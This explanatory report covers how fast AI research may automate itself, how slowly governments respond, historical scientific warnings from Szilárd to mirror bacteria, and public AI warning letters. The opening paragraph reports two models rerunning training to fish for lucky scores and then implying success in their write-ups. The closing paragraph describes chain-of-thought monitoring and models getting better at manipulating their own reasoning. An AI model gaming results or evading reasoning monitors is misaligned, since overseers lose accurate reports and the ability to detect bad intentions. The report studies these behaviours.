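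GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from older methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both then implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. However, this is only one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

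Anthropic's own experiment gave a much more favourable result. In April 2026 it asked Claude agents to find out how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The contrast with Epoch AI's test suggests that AI does best when someone else has defined success precisely, though the two tasks also differed in subject and difficulty.

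Anthropic also looked at whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. A separate Claude judged the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to be better than the researchers' choice 64% of the time when the researchers had taken a wrong turn, but only about 20% of the time when they had chosen well. Anthropic thinks judgment is the part of research that people still do best, but expects AI may learn this too.

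Many researchers take that possibility seriously. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable coding and research systems for themselves, which would leave the public with less warning. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they were split on whether governments should set red lines.

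A sample of 25 prominent people cannot represent the whole field. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who know more about unreleased systems but also work among people who expect rapid progress. The interviews took place before most of the 2026 data existed. They show that concern about automated research was common in this group, but not how likely such research is to lead to an explosion.

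### How long governments take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Under its original timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared halfway through the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for models that the first draft had hardly considered. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank CFG, criticises the Act for taking over three years to pass. It adds that the Act may also have been premature, because it will be hard to amend if AI develops differently than expected.

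Governments can build expertise more quickly. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into a testing institute that November. The institute had about 30 technical staff by May 2024. The US government acted faster still in 2026, issuing its executive order on voluntary reviews about two months after Anthropic held back Mythos.

The table compares these times with growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, using METR's original rate and Anthropic's figure for recent models of one doubling every four months.

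| Government response | Time taken | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order after Mythos | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Britain's institute, to about 30 technical staff | 13 months | 3.6 times | 9.5 times |
| EU AI Act, proposal to law | 40 months | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |
| EU AI Act, proposal to fines for general-purpose models | 64 months | about 570 times | about 65,000 times |

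Either trend may not last five years, so the last row is not a forecast. Even at the slower rate, a law written around current models' abilities would be badly out of date before anyone could enforce it. Executive action avoids this delay but risks confusion like that over the June 2026 export controls.

Recognising a danger also takes time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to test, so measurement may become slower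 still.

Speed also threatens the consultation that responsible innovation relies on. This approach, which British and European research funders adopted in the 2010s, asks scientists to anticipate effects, involve the public, question their own aims and change course in response. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, argues that these steps depend on time to think and openness about the work. They would fail if AI abilities jumped every month and companies or governments kept their discoveries secret. OpenAI's Deep Research tool wrote the text and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, edited it, so it carries less weight as independent expert opinion, but the argument is easy to assess on its merits.

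This applies mainly to consultation that begins after a new ability appears. Officials could ask the public beforehand which uses of AI it would accept and who should have the power to stop a release. Lazar suggests preparing something like standard operating procedures, which officials could adapt at short notice. But the earlier answers might be of little use if the abilities turned out very different from what people had imagined.

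### What the next two years could show

The case for acting early would be much stronger if AI systems matched new human research methods in repeats of Epoch AI's test without inflating their results. It would also be stronger if progress kept accelerating at several companies as AI took over more of the work. A single jump to a new steady pace would better fit nostalgebraist's explanation. One forecast to check is the Cambridge paper's tentative extrapolation that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A METR researcher's simple model from February 2026 is more conservative, predicting 99% automation of AI research only around 2032.

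Those who would wait could cite the opposite results, such as AI writing nearly all the code without models improving any faster, or OpenAI's loss returning to its old trend. Data from ordinary work would be especially informative. If benchmark scores keep rising but the tasks that AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google in late 2028 still take a person well under an hour, then most of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would be real even in the companies best placed to use AI.

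The case for building capacity depends more on what governments do with such evidence. That case would be stronger if a testing institute found a dangerous ability before release and officials responded within weeks under rules they had already written. If outside evaluators instead keep confirming warnings months late, or companies keep redacting the most important evidence, there would be more reason to strengthen disclosure laws, and waiting for clear evidence before imposing restrictions would be riskier.

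## What earlier scientific warnings achieved, and how often they were wrong

Scientists warned about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and damage to the ozone layer before anyone had observed the harm they feared. Historians and other researchers have since worked out what several of these warnings changed. Their findings help test two claims in the dispute over planning: that governments can act usefully on a danger nobody has seen, and that scientists who urge them to do so are usually wrong.

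In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published two case studies by Katja Grace, one on the physicist Leó Szilárd and the other on the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. People often cite both as examples of scientists who noticed a danger early and reduced it, and Grace wanted to find out whether that was true.

### Szilárd's patent

Szilárd, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany for London, worked out in 1933 how a tiny reaction might grow into an enormous explosion. If a neutron, a particle from the core of an atom, hit another atom and knocked out two more neutrons, each of those could hit another atom, and the number of reactions would keep doubling. He applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and mentioned explosives in the application. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI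 Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

Grace could not establish whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or to interest the armed forces in it. Bensinger (2015) reports in *New report*, a summary of Grace's study, that he failed either way. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian favours the second explanation, because military and technical experts would have to examine a secret weapons patent closely. They had little reason to be impressed by Szilárd's patent, because nobody yet knew of an atom that behaved as his scheme required. He planned to begin his search with iridium, 15 places from uranium in the periodic table.

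In December 1938 scientists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Szilárd saw at once that this might be the reaction he had been looking for. His five years of thinking about such a reaction gave him less of a lead than one might expect. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a uranium chain reaction independently within about a week. Szilárd's early start mattered mainly because it left him more prepared than anyone else to argue for secrecy.

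### Physicists who agreed not to publish

Szilárd wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. He had proposed something similar in the mid-1930s and predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge described the same dilemma more than 40 years later.

Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs what happened from letters, telegrams and interviews. Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilárd's first request with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he thought unlikely, and Szilárd by assuming that the chain reaction would work and preparing for it.

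In February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot in Paris that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. By then Germany had invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's own papers, and by early April Szilárd and his friends had persuaded a laboratory in Washington, several leading British physicists and, despite his doubts, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to support secrecy.

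Joliot's team refused because they believed in open science and risked losing credit and research money if somebody else published first. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the pact, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also thought the finding was already public, because an American news service had mistakenly reported that the Washington laboratory had found the same neutrons before them. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction.

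Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success", but it might not have gained much time even if the French had joined. Bohr, Fermi and the French all doubted that physicists could circulate papers privately in several countries without copies reaching Germany.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, worked better. Szilárd withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. Columbia also kept secret Fermi's discovery that carbon would work in a reactor. Around the start of June, the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. In mid-June two Californian researchers published a step towards making plutonium, and the protests that followed helped to settle the argument in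 favour of secrecy. Within a few weeks Breit had stopped all sensitive publication in the United States without a government order.

Fermi's carbon measurement may have been the most important secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied instead on heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists did publish accurate measurements of carbon and the Germans apparently missed them. Soviet officials also guessed from the secrecy itself that the United States was working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing in journals.

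Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. One was that about half of Germany's leading nuclear physicists had emigrated. The most lasting result was the system for checking papers. Wellerstein told Grace that this system gradually developed into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

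### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. They warned him that Germany might make atomic bombs and suggested that the United States try to build them first.

Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a uranium committee, but the government spent only about $15 million on the work in the next three years, compared with $1.8 billion in the three years after that. The low early spending is evidence against the usual view, repeated in Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

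The push for a full programme came mostly from Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working there, realised how little uranium a bomb might need and sent the government a secret memorandum. A British committee investigated and concluded in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb. Its report later significantly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, but the head of Roosevelt's committee at first filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States and persuade influential Americans.

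Wellerstein doubts that the letter sped up the bomb, since another part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee without it. Ord, by contrast, says Szilárd did more than anyone else to get the US government involved. Wellerstein's account fits the spending and the dates better, but he admits it is speculative. The committee may, for example, have kept some scientists available who would otherwise have gone into other war work. Either way, the government committed serious money only after scientists had calculated that a bomb was practical and somebody had made sure the right officials heard about it.

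Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Ord thinks the race was still reasonable given what the scientists knew at the time. But he adds that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German project, and that Soviet spies used American research to speed up the Soviet bomb. Critics of AI warnings have similarly asked whether those warnings sped up the development of AI.

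### Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory planned to put the combined, or "recombinant", DNA back into the bacterium. One fear was that gut bacteria carrying the virus's genes might spread cancer. Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns.

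A year later, new methods made it much easier to combine the DNA of any two organisms. Worried biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some kinds of experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone complied, including scientists who disagreed with the halt.

In February 1975, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists, to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They recommended resuming the research under safety rules that grew stricter as the apparent risk increased, and deferring a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the work, made its grants conditional on the resulting guidelines. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

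The dangers that worried the conference participants were immediate, since laboratories were ready to do the experiments. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants had spent little time on anything more than five years away. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The guidelines became looser as scientists learned more, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known that the dangers were so small. Grace adds that people can sensibly take precautions against a disaster they think is unlikely.

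The conference improved laboratory practice. Rapid progress had attracted scientists from other fields who had never learned to handle microbes safely, and the new rules forced them to learn. The conference may also have averted regulation, which many participants wanted to avoid. No federal regulations followed, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Whether averting regulation was a benefit depends on whether scientists or governments would have written better rules. Baltimore thinks one possible drawback is that worry about engineered germs distracted people from natural ones, which are probably still more effective as weapons.

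It is much harder to say whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. They relied partly on weakened *E. coli* that was not supposed to survive outside a laboratory, but the bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. Grace also gives an example of how partial protection can fail, in which organisms escape about once a month and safety rules halve the chance of an escape. The rules would halve the problem if the organisms caused brief stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that outcome by only about a month.

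The scientists might also have been reluctant to stop their own field for long. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work. The organisers initially planned to avoid a vote on their recommendations, and they did not publish a dissenting group's views at length. On the last evening, a law professor described what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. His talk frightened many participants, and they drew up recommendations the next day.

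### The ozone layer and mirror bacteria

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries restricted spray cans in the late 1970s, largely because of this prediction. Worldwide agreement came only after scientists had observed serious damage. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control the gases.

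The treaty has worked well. At its worst in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). The agency's head says the layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades (Wang, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*). Weather also affects the size of the hole, so the long-term trend is better evidence than any single season.

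A recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things generally use only one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the other. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) explains the fear that such a bacterium could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to attempts to create one and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

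The scientists who warned about mirror life expected a mirror bacterium to take at least a decade to build. In *Science*, in a passage that GMWatch reprints, they asked funders not to support the work "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the organism, much as the proposed treaty on superintelligence does for AI.

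Scientists and funders responded quickly. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger government action later.

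Scientists have probably given up little through this restraint so far. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post, describes mirror life as a small, thinly funded field that was decades from success. Even so, Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, and others have argued that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Zhu considers a mirror organism far beyond present-day science. Mirror molecules may also make useful drugs, because they seem to last longer in the body. Restraint will be harder to maintain if a laboratory gets close to creating mirror life, and the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop it was growing, BBC Science Focus reports.

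### Six features that make early action hard

AI Impacts, a research group, lists six features that might make it harder to deal with a risk in advance:

- novelty: the danger is unlike earlier problems
- low scientific concern: few highly respected scientists are worried
- complex prediction: the reasoning is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change
- narrow solution: the remedy is of little use unless the danger is real
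- little feedback: people get one attempt, with few signs along the way of whether it is working
- early action: work begins fifteen years or more before people expect the danger

Some people had suggested that efforts to make AI safe had all six features, and that very few successful past efforts had them all. AI Impacts wanted to know whether efforts with all six usually fail or whether people rarely attempt them, since only a record of failure would justify pessimism.

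The table compares the cases. The first three columns broadly follow AI Impacts and Grace, while the other columns are rougher judgements based on the same definitions.

| Feature | Patent, 1934 | Letter, 1939 | Asilomar, 1975 | Ozone, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low scientific concern | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
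| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow solution | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Little feedback | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Fifteen-year lead | Perhaps | Probably not | No | No | Perhaps | Mostly not |

Szilárd's patent fits the list best but achieved the least. Respected scientists led the warnings about recombinant DNA, ozone and mirror bacteria, and all three warnings led to some action within a few years. Five cases are too few to prove that scientific support made the difference, but they suggest that it helps.

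In 2015, Grace wrote that AI researchers were rarely the people leading action on AI risk. But by 2026, interviews about automated AI research showed that many of the field's leading researchers took the risks seriously. Most of the long lead time has also gone. Anthropic held back Mythos because of what it could already do, although an AI takeover might still be many years away.

People can get feedback on some AI dangers but not others. Companies release new models every few months and can learn from the misuse of each one, but nobody could learn from a successful AI takeover. Some remedies, such as better-protected power grids, would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, but others, such as a cap on training runs, would not. AI still clearly has two of the six features, because the danger is new and the reasoning about it is complex. The list is therefore a weaker reason for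 pessimism than it was in 2016, but part of the change is that less time remains.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is mostly about missed warnings, such as those on lead in petrol, but one chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looks for cases of this. It counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gives "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and warning labels count as measures, but a decision to study the risk further does not.

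Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, and finally articles in scientific journals. If experts disagreed, they generally rejected the claim of a false alarm unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

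| Category | Share of the 88 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | About a third | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| Still unsettled | About a third | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | Part of the remainder | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Too narrow a view of the risk | Part of the remainder | Nuclear power, where critics overlooked waste and cost |
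| Trade-off between risks | Part of the remainder | Nitrites in meat, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
| False alarm | 4 cases | Swine flu in 1976 |

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains had usually returned in force the following winter, and a panel of experts unanimously supported vaccinating the whole American population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people, and doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December. The government spent over $100 million on the vaccinations and probably about as much on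 the lawsuits that followed.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, essentially an if-then commitment. By some accounts, a few officials discussed this during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since an epidemic in 1957 had arrived early, when people had received only about a quarter of the doses. In 1976, though, storing the vaccine would have avoided nearly all the harm.

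The other three cases were less dramatic. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it does not have this effect in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon after animal experiments suggested harm. They approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, by which time the World Health Organization had found it safe. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted in case a disease called Southern corn leaf blight ruined the harvest again. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

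Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, and suggest that the many mistaken claims of false alarm are partly the result of deliberate efforts by industry to create doubt. Their study is good evidence against the claim that regulators often act against imaginary dangers, because most of its cases came from critics who had strong reason to choose convincing ones. But it cannot show how often warnings are wrong in general, because the 88 cases were not a random sample of past warnings.

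Hansen and Tickner judged only about 29 of the 88 warnings to involve real risks, so the figure of four false alarms in 88, or 4.5%, does not mean that the other 84 warnings were right. If only those 29 and the four false alarms are counted, about one in eight was false. If regulators had also acted in all of the roughly 29 unsettled cases, and every one later proved harmless, false alarms would make up about 38% of the 88. This is an upper extreme, but it shows how much the rate depends on the unsettled cases.

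Some warnings may stay unresolved for decades, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. At one point, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category of "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A company that sells an unfairly suspected product loses money whether or not scientists consider the question settled.

Leaving out alarms that did not lead to regulation makes sense for a study of regulators, but less so for judging the scientists who raise them. The warning about the MMR vaccine was wrong, and fewer British parents vaccinated their children because of it. It does not count as a false alarm in the study because governments went on recommending the vaccine. Recombinant DNA is not among the four false alarms either, although the feared dangers proved almost non-existent. Its rules were conditions of funding more than regulations.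 Two of the four, the swine flu programme and the extra corn, were preparations and did not restrict anyone's product. Only food irradiation was a case of regulators holding back a promising technology.

It is also uncertain whether false alarms are rarer than missed warnings. The European Environment Agency says they are "few and far between" by comparison, but its editors and advisers chose the missed warnings as case studies. Those cases show that missing a warning can do terrible harm, but not how often it happens.

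A warning that people heed can also look false afterwards, because the precautions prevented the harm that would have proved it right. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form substances that cause cancer. American regulators required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add a chemical that blocks the reaction, and within a year nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these substances. Critics later called the episode an unfounded scare. This defense does not apply to the swine flu warning, because the virus appeared nowhere the next winter, even in countries that had vaccinated no one.

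### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from 1939 may be that a single team can make a voluntary pact fail. Joliot refused mostly for ordinary reasons, such as credit, funding and doubt that others would keep their word, and AI companies have the same reasons today. Restraint worked in 1940 partly because a few journal editors could reach almost everyone in the field. Biologists kept to the halt of 1974 without enforcement, but the field's main funder backed the guidelines that followed Asilomar. AI companies pay for their own research and need not publish it, so the nearest equivalent point of control is probably the supply of advanced chips.

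Berg believes that Americans lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once it looked profitable, and he advises scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive. Scientists can still follow that advice for mirror bacteria, but it comes too late for AI, which already earns companies a lot of money.

Ord also uses the history of Soviet spying to estimate that even an AI developer as secure as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. He considers that too soon to put off safety research until AI becomes powerful. He concedes that the Soviet Union had unusually good spies, and he warns against relying too heavily on the nuclear comparison because the world is not in a total war and AI is not simply a weapon.

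The false-alarm figures apply least well to AI. Most of the 88 cases involved substances or diseases that scientists could test on animals or track in patients, which nobody can do for an AI takeover. The harm from a mistake also varies too much for a simple count to be conclusive. An unnecessary label on a sweetener does little harm, while an unnecessary decades-long halt to AI could do more than all four false alarms combined.

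Biologists loosened the rules on recombinant DNA step by step and watched for problems, which is partly how they learned that it was fairly safe. Governments could relax limits on access to a new AI model in the same way, starting with a few trusted users and tightening the limits again if misuse appeared. They could not test a ban on superintelligence this way, because somebody would have to build a superintelligence to find out whether the ban was necessary.

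## The public warnings about AI and the dispute over their credibility

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who cannot easily stop a machine should be very sure they have given it the right purpose. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* recounts that four years later the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Both were writing mainly for other scientists, but since 2014 scientists have taken such warnings to the public. They first asked for more research, then for a pause, and more recently for inspectors, registries and international bodies.

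### From research to a pause

In May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was studying those risks seriously, but they did not ask for a law or a pause.

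Many AI researchers signed the next warning, an open letter of January 2015, as did Hawking and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, gives the letter's title as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial AI*. The signers wanted researchers to work on making AI do what people want as well as on making it more capable. The letter was mostly hopeful, and a programme of research grants soon followed.

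The institute made a much bigger demand on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a new letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to force them to stop if they refused. The letter described "an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It also called for AI regulators, audits and legal liability for harm, but the pause got most of the attention. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publishing the letter, and more than 50,000 people signed within two months. The best-known signers included Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple.

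Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". On 30 May he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that contained no technical detail. Its single 22-word sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) lists other signers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and a former president of Estonia. Nobody from Meta signed, and neither did Musk or Wozniak.

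The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told reporters that readers of a longer text might miss the main point or object to small details. He hoped others would think about policies. The statement therefore united people who had disagreed about the pause, but it recommended no specific action to officials.

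### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether the experts behind the pause letter agreed with it. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signer connected to their university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

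Almost none of these signers had much hope that the letter would lead to a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. Another signer admitted to not reading the whole letter.

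Some researchers signed the letter because they thought companies were developing AI too fast, and they wanted to draw attention to it. Their worries included false information, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robotics researcher, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, came closest to making the argument for acting early. He said engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI they might have only one chance to get something right.

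About three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count of those who feared extinction. Their findings still show that a signature can be weak evidence of agreement with a long letter. The extinction statement makes only one claim, so it is harder to sign for reasons unrelated to extinction. Large signature totals also call for some caution. The Future of Life Institute calls a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or the person has publicly said they signed. It checks the others mainly by email, with filters and a human review.

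### From a pause to institutions

In June 2024, thirteen current and former researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to be more open about risks and to let staff raise concerns without punishment. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) notes that Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter.

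Another group of scientists warned that September that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Fortune (2024) reports that they wanted countries to set up authorities to respond to AI incidents and risks within their borders. These authorities would cooperate, and in the long term an international body would prevent the development of the most dangerous models.

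On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" that AI must not cross, to be in place by the end of 2026. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that the signatories included ten Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* adds that senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the heads of the three companies did not.

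A month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people who agree on little else, such as Prince Harry and the American political strategist Steve Bannon. In November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in an attempt to turn this demand into rules. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the proposed prohibition had no end date, so opponents had more reason to ask who would decide that its conditions had been met.

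### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 more of the warnings came from people who build the most advanced models. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause this work. On 28 July employees of rival companies asked for something similar in a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, all employees of companies that build frontier models. More signed later. Notebookcheck names as signers Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the letter as companies.

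The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) describes this as help with slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, so the signers were not asking anyone to stop work immediately.

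On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) was more direct in *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI's internal results led him to strongly expect that the recent pace could continue until AI systems were improving themselves. He also wrote that one of OpenAI's main safety tools was becoming less reliable. The company's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it monitors this text for signs of bad intentions. It avoids training the models on what the text should look like, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything. But Pachocki wrote that models could do more without writing anything down and were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

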